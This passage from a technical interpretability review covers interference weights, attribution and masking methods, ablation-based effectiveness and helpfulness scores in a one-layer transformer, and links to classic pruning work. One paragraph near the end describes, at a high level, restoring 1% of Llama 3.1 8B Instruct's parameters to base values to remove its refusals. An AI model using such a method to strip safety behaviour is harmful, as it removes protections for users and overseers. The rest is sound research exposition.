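This measure is more lenient than recall. In an invented example, 20 functional weights each raise the loss by 0.01 when ablated, and another 80 each raise it by 0.0002. A score that finds only the first 20 has a recall of 20%, but it recovers 0.2 of a possible 0.216, or 93% of the loss gain. Missing weights just above the cutoff of 0.0001, which are the hardest to distinguish from interference, has little effect on the loss gain recovered.

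Whether this is the right measure depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants the main mechanism behind ordinary predictions can accept losing the 80 weak connections, but those connections may include the ones that matter in a circuit that acts on rare inputs.

### A replication with fixed compression

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, repeated the second experiment but froze W_down at its starting values and trained only W_up and the bias. They had tried various changes to the settings and code to reproduce the original plots, and freezing W_down did so consistently across learning rates and starting scales.

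The need for this change suggests that the pattern is somewhat fragile. A network that can adjust the directions in which it stores features can arrange them to suit the circuit, which makes the interference more orderly. Stopping early and freezing W_down both limit this adjustment. Language models may also limit it, because many later layers read the same feature directions and no single set of connections can determine them. Neither toy model tests that explanation.

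Arora and colleagues then added expected gradients and learned masks to the comparison. Both kinds of method use the loss to score weights, while the four earlier scores use only the weights and activations.

### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, developed expected gradients to measure how much each part of an input, such as a pixel, contributes to a prediction. The gradient of the output with respect to a pixel measures the effect of a tiny change in that pixel, but it can be zero for an important pixel if the output has levelled off.

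An older method, integrated gradients, avoids this by moving gradually from a reference input to the actual one and averaging the gradients along the way. It typically needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations for each input, and the result depends on the reference. With a black reference image, for example, black pixels never count as important. Expected gradients draws a random reference from the data and a random point on the path each time, and averages over many such draws.

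For virtual weights, the natural reference is a network in which all of them are zero. If α is a random fraction between 0 and 1, the score for the weight from feature j to output i is

score(j → i) = −Uᵢⱼ × E[∂L/∂Uᵢⱼ, measured with all weights multiplied by α]

The scores for all the weights add up to the fall in loss between the network with no virtual weights and the complete network. A weight's score is negative if, on balance, the weight increases the loss.

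With squared error as the loss, the gradient on one example is 2(y′ᵢ − yᵢ)xⱼ if output i is active, and zero otherwise. ERA averages xⱼ over the examples where the output is active. Expected gradients is therefore much like ERA with an extra factor for the output error, measured at partial strength. That factor lets it distinguish a helpful contribution from a harmful one of the same size.

The table compares two weights on one invented example with no bias. Both sources have a strength of 1. The first output should be 1, and the second should be 0.

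| Connection | Virtual weight | ERA | Expected gradients | Rise in loss if ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interference | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

For the real connection, the gradient at full strength is zero because the output is already correct. At a fraction α of full strength, the output is α, so the gradient is 2(α − 1), which averages −1 and gives a score of 1. An ordinary gradient taken from the finished network would miss this connection. The score exactly matches the ablation effect because each output here has only one input. When several inputs contribute to the same output, the two measures can differ.

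### Learning which weights to keep

A mask multiplies each virtual weight by 1 to keep it or by 0 to remove it. Olah and colleagues suggested learning a mask along the lines of Drori's *Sparsely Connected Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025). Gradient descent can't adjust a strict choice between 0 and 1, because a small change to the number that determines the choice usually leaves the choice, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

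Drori works around this by training a number for each connection, which a sigmoid converts into a soft value between 0 and 1. The network keeps the connection if the soft value exceeds 0.5 and removes it otherwise. Training calculates gradients as if the network had used the soft value directly, which is called a straight-through estimator. A penalty on the mask pushes connections towards removal unless they help enough to outweigh the penalty. The strength of the penalty determines how many connections remain, so each level of density needs its own training run.

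Arora and colleagues avoid the penalty. Their method, Matryoshka Attribution, gives each weight a trainable score. At every training step it chooses a random budget k, anywhere from one weight to all but one. The mask value for each weight is

mask = sigmoid(score + c)

where c is a constant chosen so that the mask values add up to k. The method multiplies the weights by these values, measures the loss and adjusts the scores to reduce it. With a small budget, a weight needs a high score to keep most of its strength. Because the budget varies throughout training, one run produces a complete ranking from the most to the least useful weight.

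In the toy model, Arora and colleagues trained each method for 3,000 steps with one example per step. They tried the mask with the optimisers SGD, which follows the gradient directly, and Adam, which adapts the size of each step to recent gradients. All three new methods far outperformed the four earlier scores. Expected gradients best recovered the known important weights in A. When they compared precision with loss gain, all three methods came close to the ideal baseline, which ranks weights by their measured ablation effects.

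The improvement is plausible because the new methods take into account how far each output is from the correct answer, whereas ERA doesn't distinguish useful contributions from mistakes. Language model outputs can also be compared with correct answers, because the next token in the training text is known. Scale is the harder problem, since the toy model has 16,384 virtual weights and a dictionary of ten million features has about six billion times as many pairs.

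A mask stores a value for every possible connection, so its memory use grows with the square of the dictionary size. Drori suggests first using co-occurrence statistics to select perhaps 1,000 candidate connections per feature, then learning a mask over those alone. For ten million features, this would leave ten billion candidates instead of 100 trillion. Like the co-activation scores, however, this selection could miss successful inhibition and discard the connection before the mask is learned.

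### Removing many weights at once

Loss gain adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time. Simplifying a network requires removing thousands together, and the combined effect can differ from the sum.

Suppose a ReLU output with no bias should be zero, and one active feature contributes 0.4 to it while another contributes −0.4. The two cancel, so the output is correct. Removing the negative weight raises the output to 0.4 and adds a squared error of 0.16, so it counts as functional under single-weight ablation. Removing only the positive weight has no effect because the ReLU turns −0.4 into zero, and removing both has no effect either. The negative weight is useful only because it cancels the interference from the positive one, and a description of the ideal circuit needs neither.

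The sum of the effects of removing each connection alone can also be too low. If two contributions of 0.5 combine to produce a correct output of 1, removing either one adds a squared error of 0.25, for a sum of 0.5, but removing both adds a squared error of 1.

Arora and colleagues therefore tested the weights jointly. For each score, they kept the k highest-ranked weights unchanged, set the rest to zero and measured the loss on test data, repeating this for different values of k. The mask trained with Adam gave the cleanest curve of loss against k. It ranked even the interference weights by how helpful they were, which the other methods did poorly, and at some values of k the filtered network had a lower loss than the unfiltered one.

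The joint test somewhat favours the mask, because it measures almost the same quantity that the mask's training minimises, which is the loss when many weights are removed together. Expected gradients recovered the weights in A best, so the better method depends on whether the aim is to identify the intended circuit or to preserve performance with fewer weights.

A trained network can improve when it loses some of its virtual weights, because training can't adjust those weights separately. In the replication, each output has 128 virtual weights, and training controls them through only 16 numbers in W_up. When training can make no further progress, the loss can't be reduced along 16 independent directions of change, but it may still fall along some of the other 112.

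A mask can change the virtual weights in ways that training could not. Setting one virtual weight to zero without changing the others would generally require giving the model a seventeenth dimension. This is also why ablating one virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters, as *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* notes.

The lower loss therefore supports the idea that some virtual weights are harmful by-products of compression. It also means that the filtered network makes different errors from the original, so a researcher trying to explain one of the original network's mistakes might find that the filter has removed the cause.

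### How closely the toy models resemble language models

Olah and colleagues adjusted the second model until it showed the patterns they had seen in a language model, so the match is weak evidence that language models work the same way. The first toy model is a reinterpretation of a network from Elhage and colleagues, who likewise found it very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks.

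The test also leaves out several difficulties. The researchers know every feature in advance, while a dictionary may split, merge or miss features. The second model's input features are independent, so it lacks the helpful overlaps between related features that appeared in the network trained on Wikipedia word lists. All its information passes through one bottleneck in a single step, and it has no attention path that could offset a direct one.

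The ideal weights in A are also never negative. A score can therefore rank every negative weight last without losing any part of the intended circuit, although it may lose weights that cancel interference. In a language model, the same rule would discard genuine suppression, which ERA and TWERA handle worst and this comparison does not test.

Finally, the target circuit is sparse by design. Only about 1% of the virtual weights in the second model correspond to a connection in A, so a good score needs to pick out a small set of weights. A toy model can't show whether a language model's functional weights are equally rare when described in terms of its tokens and dictionary features.

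## Removing single weights from a one-layer transformer

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies the ablation test to a transformer trained on real text. The transformer has only one layer, so Turner and colleagues could write out all its virtual weights and estimate how much each one changes the model's output. For smaller sets of weights, they also measured whether ablation raises or lowers the loss.

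### Expanding the model into virtual weights

The model has about 2.9 million parameters. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, and its single layer consists of four attention heads and an MLP with 1,024 neurons. It has neither normalisation nor bias terms.

Turner and colleagues trained the transformer on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. Its loss on held-out text is 3.38 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). A model that gave all 4,096 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 8.32 nats per token.

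The model can predict the correct token even when each of its paths scores a wrong token highest. For example, some of the training text consists of academic paper titles in capital letters, and the model can finish "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter, by predicting "E" after "IN". The direct path's highest-scoring token is " Mrs". The attention path's is "ely", although every letter so far is a capital. The MLP path's is "ATION", which would produce "ACETYLCHOLINATION", a word that doesn't exist. "E" has the highest total because it scores fairly highly in all three paths.

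The high score for "ely" could come from a connection that is useful in other texts or from interference. To find out which, researchers have to break the paths into single connections between units with clear meanings. Turner and colleagues kept the attention heads and replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features. Each feature has a JumpReLU, a function that outputs its input unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise.

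The expanded model has six families of virtual weights. Its input side has 5,120 sources, one for each of the 4,096 tokens and each of the 1,024 positions.

| From | To | Path | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions | Logits | Direct | 21.0 million |
| Tokens and positions | Transcoder features | Direct | 21.0 million |
| Transcoder features | Logits | Direct | 16.8 million |
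| Tokens and positions | Logits | Through each attention head | 83.9 million |
| Tokens and positions | Transcoder features | Through each attention head | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions | Attention scores | Within each attention head | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model.

For a weight that passes through an attention head, the source token's activation is the total attention the head gives it. If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to one comma and 0.2 to another, the comma token has an activation of 0.5. The weights that determine attention scores belong to pairs of tokens, because each score depends on both the attending token and the token it attends to.

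Turner and colleagues calculate the transcoder's error on each token and add that error's effect to the logits, so the expanded model makes exactly the same predictions as the original. This correction doesn't belong to any virtual weight, so they leave it out of the scoring. The scores for weights into and out of features therefore cover only the part of the MLP's computation that the transcoder captures.

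### Effectiveness: how much a weight changes the output

Removing a weight changes the probabilities that the model gives to the next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and is zero if nothing has changed. For small changes it has a simple approximation. Let p be the list of the model's probabilities, and let a be the list of the weight's contributions to the logits. Then

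KL ≈ ½ aᵀFa, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the probabilities are to changes in the logits. *FAdam* (2024) proves the general form of this approximation by expanding the KL divergence as a Taylor series around the point of no change. The constant term is zero because a distribution does not differ from itself, and the linear term is also zero. That leaves the second-order term, whose coefficient is half the matrix of second derivatives. This matrix is the Fisher matrix, as *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) also states.

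The quantity aᵀFa is the variance of the weight's contributions across the vocabulary, with each token counted in proportion to its probability. If a weight raised every logit by the same amount, the variance would be zero and the softmax probabilities would not change.

A weight w from a source with activation s to a single logit adds sw to that logit and nothing to the others. If p now stands for the model's probability for that one target token, the variance is

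p(sw)² − (p × sw)² = s²w² p(1 − p)

Halving this and averaging over the text gives the weight's effectiveness:

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

Suppose a source is active with strength 1 on 1% of tokens and has weights to two target tokens. One weight is 2, and the model gives its target a probability of 0.000001. Its effectiveness is ½ × 4 × 0.01 × 0.000001, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats. The other weight is 0.5, and the model gives its target a probability of 0.2. Its effectiveness is ½ × 0.25 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ nats.

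The smaller weight has 10,000 times the effect because its target is a plausible next token. Raising the logit of a token that has almost no chance of coming next hardly changes the probabilities. The approximation works reasonably well in both cases. The exact KL divergences, averaged in the same way, are 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

As a rough guide to which effects are large, Turner and colleagues suggest comparing each one with an equal share of the trained model's improvement in loss over uniform guessing. That improvement is 4.94 nats, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats for each of the 331 million virtual weights. In the example, the weight of 2 has about this much effect, and the weight of 0.5 has more than 10,000 times as much.

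The formula also saves computation because the average does not involve w. Turner and colleagues needed only one pass over about 537 million tokens to add up s²p(1 − p) for each source and target, and could multiply by ½w² at the end. Unlike ERA and TWERA, effectiveness depends on how plausible the target is, but Turner and colleagues found the scores quite similar in practice and advise readers not to attach much importance to the change.

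### Helpfulness: whether the change improves predictions

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss from ablating a weight, the measure Olah and colleagues used as the ideal baseline in their toy models. Researchers can calculate it exactly for a weight that connects to a logit, without rerunning the model.

The loss on one token is log Z − zₜ, where zₜ is the logit of the correct next token and Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Ablation lowers the target's logit by sw, so the target's share of Z shrinks by a factor of e^(−sw). This multiplies Z by 1 − p(1 − e^(−sw)), and the loss changes by the logarithm of that number. If the target happens to be the correct token, the loss also rises by sw, because ablation has lowered the correct token's own logit. Averaging over the text gives

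helpfulness = E[log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw × c]

where c is 1 when the target is the correct next token and 0 otherwise.

The table applies both formulas to three invented weights. The source is again active with strength 1 on 1% of tokens, and the third column describes only those tokens.

| Virtual weight | Model's probability for the target | How often the target is correct | Effectiveness (nats) | Helpfulness (nats) |
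|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000001 | Never | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | −0.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 20% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | −3.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The two weights of 0.5 are equally effective because effectiveness does not depend on which token is correct. Removing either one lowers the target's predicted probability from 20% to about 13%. This makes the predictions worse if the target is correct 20% of the time and better if it is correct only 10% of the time. If the target is correct about 16% of the time, removing the weight makes the predictions neither better nor worse.

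A positive weight to a token that never follows its source is always harmful. Since c is always zero, only the logarithm remains. When the source is active, sw is positive and e^(−sw) is less than 1, so the number inside the logarithm is less than 1 and the logarithm is negative. Removing the weight therefore lowers the loss every time the source is active, although the reduction may be tiny. By the same reasoning, a negative weight to such a token is always helpful.

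For weights to logits, rearranging the formula shows how the two measures are related:

helpfulness = (average KL divergence) + w × E[s(c − p)]

Effectiveness approximates the KL divergence, which is never negative, so a positive weight can be harmful only if the model overestimates its target when the source is active. The average E[s(c − p)] is also the rate at which the loss would fall if w increased slightly with everything else fixed. If training could adjust each virtual weight separately and continued until no adjustment reduced the loss, this average would be zero for every weight, and no weight to a logit could be harmful. Harmful weights can exist because training stopped too early or because virtual weights share parameters.

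### Weights to features and attention weights

A weight into a transcoder feature affects the logits only by changing the feature's activation. Turner and colleagues measure this change, Δf, with the counterfactual score, which compares the activation with and without the weight. The effectiveness is then

½ E[Δf² × Varₚ(v)]

where Varₚ(v) is the variance of the feature's logit weights, again with each token counted in proportion to its probability.

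The threshold can make Δf much larger than the weight's contribution. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 3 and an input of 3.2, of which one weight supplies 0.5. Without that weight the input would be 2.7, so the activation would fall from 3.2 to zero.

Attention weights are harder to score because changing one attention score shifts the head's attention at every position. The arithmetic is the same as for the output probabilities. If a position receives 20% of a head's attention, subtracting 0.5 from its score lowers this to about 13%, and the other positions gain in proportion to the attention they already have. The effect on the logits depends on how the position's contribution differs from the average across all positions, so the shift has no effect if every position contributes the same thing.

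Attention weights also affect the logits by changing the inputs to the features. To simplify the calculation, Turner and colleagues assume that these changes do not switch any feature on or off, and that the effects of different features are independent. They also treat repeated uses of the same token in a text as separate. The effectiveness scores for attention weights are therefore rougher than those for weights to logits.

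Researchers have no quick formula for the helpfulness of weights into features or attention scores, so they have to run the model without the weight and compare the losses. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so even finding out whether a weight helps on average takes a lot of text. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens for their random samples of weights and gave each average a 95% confidence interval.

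### Which tokens follow "IN"

The connection from "IN" to "utions" is the largest weight from "IN", but its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the token's most effective weights. Because these weights all have the same source, their effectiveness differs only because of their size and how plausible their targets are. The weight to "utions" is the largest, so the model must give "utions" a far lower probability after "IN" than it gives the targets of the most effective weights. In the "ACETYLCHOLINE" example, other paths lower the score of "utions" enough to keep its probability low.

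Sorting by effectiveness instead of size removes "utions" from the top of the list and raises "E" to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. The other most effective targets are also capital letters or groups of capitals that could plausibly continue a word, as expected since "IN" appears mostly in capitalised text. Sorting by helpfulness gives largely the same order for these top few weights.

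Effectiveness also varies much more than size. Among the weights from "IN", it spans ten orders of magnitude and is roughly lognormal, with a median about 10,000 times lower than the maximum. If the weight to "utions" is only about 1,000 times lower than the maximum, it is probably more effective than most of the token's other weights, and a filter that removed only the less effective half would keep it. The distribution has no gap between effective and ineffective weights to suggest a natural cutoff.

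Since "utions" never follows "IN", the helpfulness formula confirms that the weight is harmful. The formula also supports the argument that the weight comes from superposition. If the weight were a separate parameter, decreasing it would always lower the loss, because c would always be zero. Gradient descent would push it down whenever "IN" appeared, so a weight that started near zero could not become large and positive. More training would lower it further, so stopping early can't explain its size either.

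In the actual model, the weight is the dot product of two vectors that also determine thousands of other weights. Suppose the token "contrib" needs a large weight to "utions" to complete "contributions". If the embeddings of "contrib" and "IN" overlap, strengthening this connection also strengthens the connection from "IN" to "utions". Training may leave this side effect in place because other paths can easily suppress "utions" after "IN".

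Ablation would class the suppressing weights as functional even if they had no other use. Testing weights in combination could reveal such cases, but Arora and colleagues point out that a complete causal account of n components would require running the model 2ⁿ times, once for each subset.

Turner and colleagues believe this is the first interference weight anyone has demonstrated in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss. In their survey, Shi and colleagues reserve the strongest claims about a feature for cases where researchers intervene on it and measure the change in behaviour. Ablating a weight provides this kind of evidence for a connection.

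The example is also convincing because it uses no learned features. The model's largest direct connection from "IN" makes its predictions worse, and a poor dictionary can't be the cause. This needs an explanation even if one rejects dictionaries altogether.

### Three transcoder features

The largest weights are sometimes quite helpful, as they are for one transcoder feature that responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights to the logits promote the Chinese full stop and tokens for the first bytes of Chinese characters. The model's vocabulary has only 4,096 tokens, so it represents most of these characters byte by byte. The strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European" and " fran", which don't belong in Chinese text. Sorting the weights by effectiveness hardly changes the top of the list. The feature resembles the Arabic and Hebrew features that Bricken and colleagues found,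 but here the ablation measurements confirm that the sensible-looking weights improve predictions.

A second feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script, which are implausible after a French word. Most of these connections have a small, harmful effect. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, as it did with "utions".

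However, some of the feature's most harmful weights stay near the top. Their targets are plausible, so they change the probabilities as much as many helpful weights do. For example, suppose the French feature promotes a common French word that the model gives a probability of 20% whenever the feature is active. If the word comes next only 10% of the time, the weight is as harmful as the one in the last row of the table above, but effectiveness alone would not distinguish it from a helpful weight. Most of this feature's highly effective weights are helpful, but a researcher has to measure helpfulness to find and remove the harmful ones.

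The newline feature, whose position inputs nearly cancel, shows how the scores help with weights that don't lead to the logits. Its 50 strongest activations all occur in repeated blocks of declarations, such as lists of class members in Java, TypeScript and C# code. Its weights to the logits promote newlines and other whitespace.

The weights into the feature make little sense when ranked by size. The direct weight from the newline token is positive but smaller than those from many other tokens. The strongest negative weights come from whitespace tokens, although some of these tokens weakly activate the feature. Ranking the weights by effectiveness or helpfulness instead puts the whitespace tokens and the newline first.

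Turner and colleagues used this ranking to work out what activates the feature. The feature gets most of its input through attention, from tokens that are common in code, such as "public" and ");". Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this input, so attention alone can't determine which of them activates the feature. The direct path distinguishes them with negative weights that suppress the feature on whitespace tokens other than the newline.

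Suppose the feature needs an input of 5 to activate, and attention supplies 6 inside a block of declarations. A newline adds 0.2, so the feature activates with strength 6.2. A tab subtracts 3, leaving an input of 3, so the feature stays inactive. Without the weight from the tab, the feature would activate with strength 6 on every tab in the block, and the model would wrongly predict more whitespace. These invented numbers show why a negative weight can matter more than the positive weight from the token that the feature responds to.

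Negative weights matter across the whole model, making up about 30% of the total effectiveness. Turner and colleagues summed the effectiveness of every virtual weight and got 3.62 nats for the positive weights and 1.59 nats for the negative ones.

### Helpfulness across the range of effectiveness

Turner and colleagues chose the four cases above to illustrate different patterns. To see whether effective weights are generally helpful, they sampled 1,111 weights from the six families and estimated the helpfulness of each. They sampled evenly on a logarithmic scale of effectiveness rank, so about as many weights came from ranks 1,000 to 10,000 as from ranks 10,000 to 100,000. A purely random sample would have included hardly any of the most effective weights.

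The same pattern appeared in all six families. The least effective weights had close to zero helpfulness because removing them hardly changes the output. Moderately effective weights included both helpful and harmful ones, and the most effective weights in the sample were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in the sample. Sorting by the size of the virtual weights produced a similar gap in only some families.

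Turner and colleagues attribute the pattern to training. If a weight has a large effect on the output, an error in it raises the loss a lot, so training pushes strongly to correct it. A weight that hardly affects the output can point in the wrong direction and barely raise the loss. The relation between the two measures supports this explanation for weights to logits. A weight is harmful only if moving it towards zero would lower the loss, and for a highly effective weight the loss would have to fall steeply. Training removes steep slopes first, even when the parameters are shared.

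Harmful weights appeared among the French feature's most effective ones, which seems to contradict this pattern. But the plot for that feature compares its weights only with each other, while the larger sample compares weights from a whole family. The feature's most effective weights may be only moderately effective within their family, in the range where helpful and harmful weights are mixed. The sample of 1,111 out of 331 million weights could also have missed a few harmful weights with high effectiveness.

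Effectiveness is a good guide to the strongest connections in a family but a poor one in the moderate range, where researchers need to measure helpfulness to tell functional weights from harmful ones. The sample can't show how many weights fall in each range because it deliberately oversamples the most effective ones, so Turner and colleagues drew a separate sample in which every weight was equally likely to be chosen.

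## How many weights can be filtered out

Turner and colleagues wanted to know whether removing interference would leave a model small enough to read. That depends on how many of the 331 million virtual weights help the model's predictions, and by how much. They again estimated the helpfulness of each weight over a billion tokens, this time for a new sample of 7,765 weights.

### How many weights help

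On average, ablation raised the loss for 47.6% of the sampled weights. Another 12.7% were dead, meaning ablation had no effect, and the remaining 40% or so were harmful. The helpful weights vary enormously in how much they help. The table shows the sample results scaled up to the whole model, compared with the original transformer's 2.9 million parameters.

| Weights kept | Share of all virtual weights | Approximate number | Compared with the original parameters |
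|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for 90% of the total helpfulness | 2.43% | 8 million | 3 times as many |
| Enough for 99% | 13.6% | 45 million | 16 times as many |
| Every weight with positive helpfulness | 47.6% | 158 million | 54 times as many |

The total is the sum of the positive values only. Ablating the weights in the first row raises the loss by about 7 × 10⁻⁷ nats per weight. The helpful weights beyond the 99% mark make up a third of the model but average about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats each.

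Statistical significance is a poor guide to which of these weights matter. Turner and colleagues call a weight significantly helpful if its 95% confidence interval lies entirely above zero, and tens of percent of the weights pass this test. But a billion tokens are enough to detect negligible effects. An interval from 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats is significant, even though its upper end is a twenty-fifth of the equal share of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats from the previous section. The test can also miss weights that matter, since a weight with an interval from −1 × 10⁻⁸ to 9 × 10⁻⁸ nats fails it but could have an effect six times the equal share.

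Turner and colleagues tried treating effects smaller than a chosen margin as zero. A weight then counts as helpful only if the whole interval for its effect lies above the margin, and as practically zero if the whole interval lies within it. Many other weights remain uncertain or change category as the margin grows, and no margin is obviously right. One possible margin is an equal share of the model's improvement for each weight in a family, but this ranges from 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ nats for attention weights to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ nats for weights from features to logits.

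### Removing the least effective weights

Filtering removes millions of weights at once. Measuring every weight's helpfulness would take too much computation even in this small model, so Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first. They then measured the loss on text they had not used to calculate the effectiveness scores.

| Density | Virtual weights kept | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
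|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |
| 1% | 3.3 million | Large; performance is badly damaged |

Removing 85% of the weights reduces the model's improvement over uniform guessing by only 1.4%. Each of the 282 million removed weights has an effectiveness below 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, so together they account for at most 0.23 nats of the model's total effectiveness of 5.21 nats.

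The filtered model is still hard to read. Each logit receives 29,696 virtual weights from tokens, positions and features, including those that pass through attention heads. If the filter removed the same share from every family of weights, about 4,450 of them would remain at 15% density. Keeping only the 2.43% of weights that provide 90% of the helpfulness would still leave about 720 per logit. At 1% density, the filtered model has roughly as many weights as the original has parameters, but it no longer predicts text well.

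At every density, removing weights by size does much worse than removing them by effectiveness. This is partly because the families of weights use different units, so a weight of 1 may add to a logit, to a feature's input or to an attention score. Effectiveness measures all of these effects in nats. It also does better than size within each family, except for negative weights from features to logits.

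The exception may arise because effectiveness underestimates strong suppression. Suppose a feature lowers a token's logit by 5, leaving it with a probability of 0.1%. The effectiveness formula gives ½ × 25 × 0.001, or about 0.0125 nats. Without the weight, the probability would rise to 13%, and the exact KL divergence is 0.13 nats, about ten times the estimate. Such a weight would rank high by size but might not by effectiveness.

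### Earlier pruning methods

Ranking weights by their estimated effect is an old idea. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wanted to shrink networks by deleting parameters, and testing each deletion separately would have taken too long. They used the curvature of the loss instead. If a parameter has the value u, and h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to it, the estimated cost of deleting it is

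saliency = ½hu²

For weights to logits, effectiveness is ½w²E[s²p(1 − p)], which has the same form but with the average E[s²p(1 − p)] in place of h. Turner and colleagues describe effectiveness as a direct descendant of this method, because the curvature of the loss at a minimum matches the Fisher information in expectation.

The saliency formula relies on the assumption that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero and the curvature can't be negative. Under that assumption, deleting a parameter never lowers the loss, so no parameter can be harmful. Training can't adjust virtual weights separately, so the assumption fails for them, and curvature alone can't identify the harmful ones.

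The formula also assumes that deleting several parameters increases the loss by the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone. Le Cun and colleagues tested this on a network for recognising handwritten digits, which had 2,578 parameters. The predicted loss was accurate for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. After that it diverged from the measured loss, partly because interactions between parameters became more important. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the parameters with almost no change in performance.

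Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found strong interactions in every problem they studied. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, takes the interactions into account and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. The following invented example shows why this matters. Two weights, both equal to 1, carry nearly the same information, and changing them by x and y raises the loss by

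½(x² + y² + 1.8xy)

Deleting either weight alone increases the loss by 0.5. Deleting both increases it by 1.9, nearly twice the sum of the separate increases. But deleting one and raising the other to 1.9 increases the loss by only 0.095. Ablating one weight at a time would suggest that the network needs both, although either could be removed with little added loss if the other were adjusted.

In a nine-weight network trained to compute exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), Optimal Brain Damage and the simpler method of deleting the smallest weights each removed a weight that the network needed, and retraining could not repair the damage. Optimal Brain Surgeon removed the right weight and, on three standard logic problems, reduced networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy. Hassibi and Stork thought that such small networks might reveal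 the rules that had generated the data, an aim similar to that of global circuit analysis. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) applies a version of Optimal Brain Surgeon that preserves the network's activity.

Turner and colleagues did not adjust the remaining weights, so their pruning curve doesn't give the lowest loss possible at each density. Adjusting them could allow a sparser model, but they would no longer be the weights of the trained transformer, which matters if the aim is to explain how that transformer works.

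### Why filtering does not edit the original model

The digit network's 2,578 parameters controlled about 100,000 connections. Le Cun and colleagues counted parameters because one parameter could control many connections, and deleting it removed them all. Each parameter of Turner and colleagues' transformer also controls many virtual weights, but the filter removes individual virtual weights without changing the others.

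Usually, no setting of the original parameters produces the same result as filtering. To remove the weight from "IN" to "utions", a researcher could change the embedding of "IN", but this would also change the token's weights to other logits and to features, as well as its weights through attention. Changing the unembedding of "utions" would alter the weights to that logit from other tokens and features. The filtered model is therefore a separate description of the transformer, and the fact that many virtual weights can be removed doesn't show that the transformer has unneeded parameters.

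Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the base model from which Meta had trained it, and restored 1% of its parameters to their base values. This removed the model's refusals while preserving its capabilities. Anyone could make this change by editing the model's files, whereas removing 1% of the virtual weights generally doesn't correspond to any edit of those files.

### Whether the basis is the limit

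Turner and colleagues conclude that a better score would not make the model much sparser. Filtering by effectiveness starts to raise the loss noticeably while tens of percent of the weights still remain. Tens of percent also appear useful when judged by helpfulness, the most direct measure for a single weight. They suspect that the limit comes from the basis, the set of units used to describe the model (tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits).

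A small matrix shows how the basis can matter. Suppose a model has four tokens: a French noun, a French verb, an English noun and an English verb. It expects the language to stay the same and the part of speech to change, and its virtual weights are:

| | From French noun | From French verb | From English noun | From English verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To French noun | 1 | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| To French verb | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
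| To English noun | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| To English verb | −1 | −3 | 3 | 1 |

All 16 weights are nonzero, and setting any of them to zero changes the model's output. But the same matrix needs only two weights if each token is described by two properties, language (+½ for French, −½ for English) and part of speech (+½ for a noun, −½ for a verb). The two weights are 8 from language to language and −4 from part of speech to part of speech. No way of ranking the original 16 weights would reveal this simpler description. A reader would also need to know each token's properties, but that takes only eight values for four tokens.

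However, sparsity alone does not make a basis readable. For any matrix, a standard calculation called the singular value decomposition finds a basis in which the matrix is diagonal, with each input direction connected to only one output direction. The direct path from tokens to logits passes through 256 dimensions, so this calculation would reduce its 16.8 million token-to-logit weights to at most 256. But each of these would generally connect one mixture of thousands of tokens to another, and a reader might not be able to interpret the mixtures.

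In *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues tried to find sparser bases this way. Their method discards directions that hardly vary or don't affect the next layer, then chooses new directions based on how strongly they influence that layer. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proves that this makes the connections diagonal when the layers are purely linear.

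The method worked well on a small image classifier, whose accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original with only 25 connections between each pair of layers. A single direction in each layer distinguished animals from vehicles. In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions while the loss rose by less than 0.1 nats. However, principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, did almost as well, and the method's directions were hard to interpret apart from a few that tracked position. The method also allows no more features than dimensions, so these results don't show whether a better dictionary of overlapping features would help.

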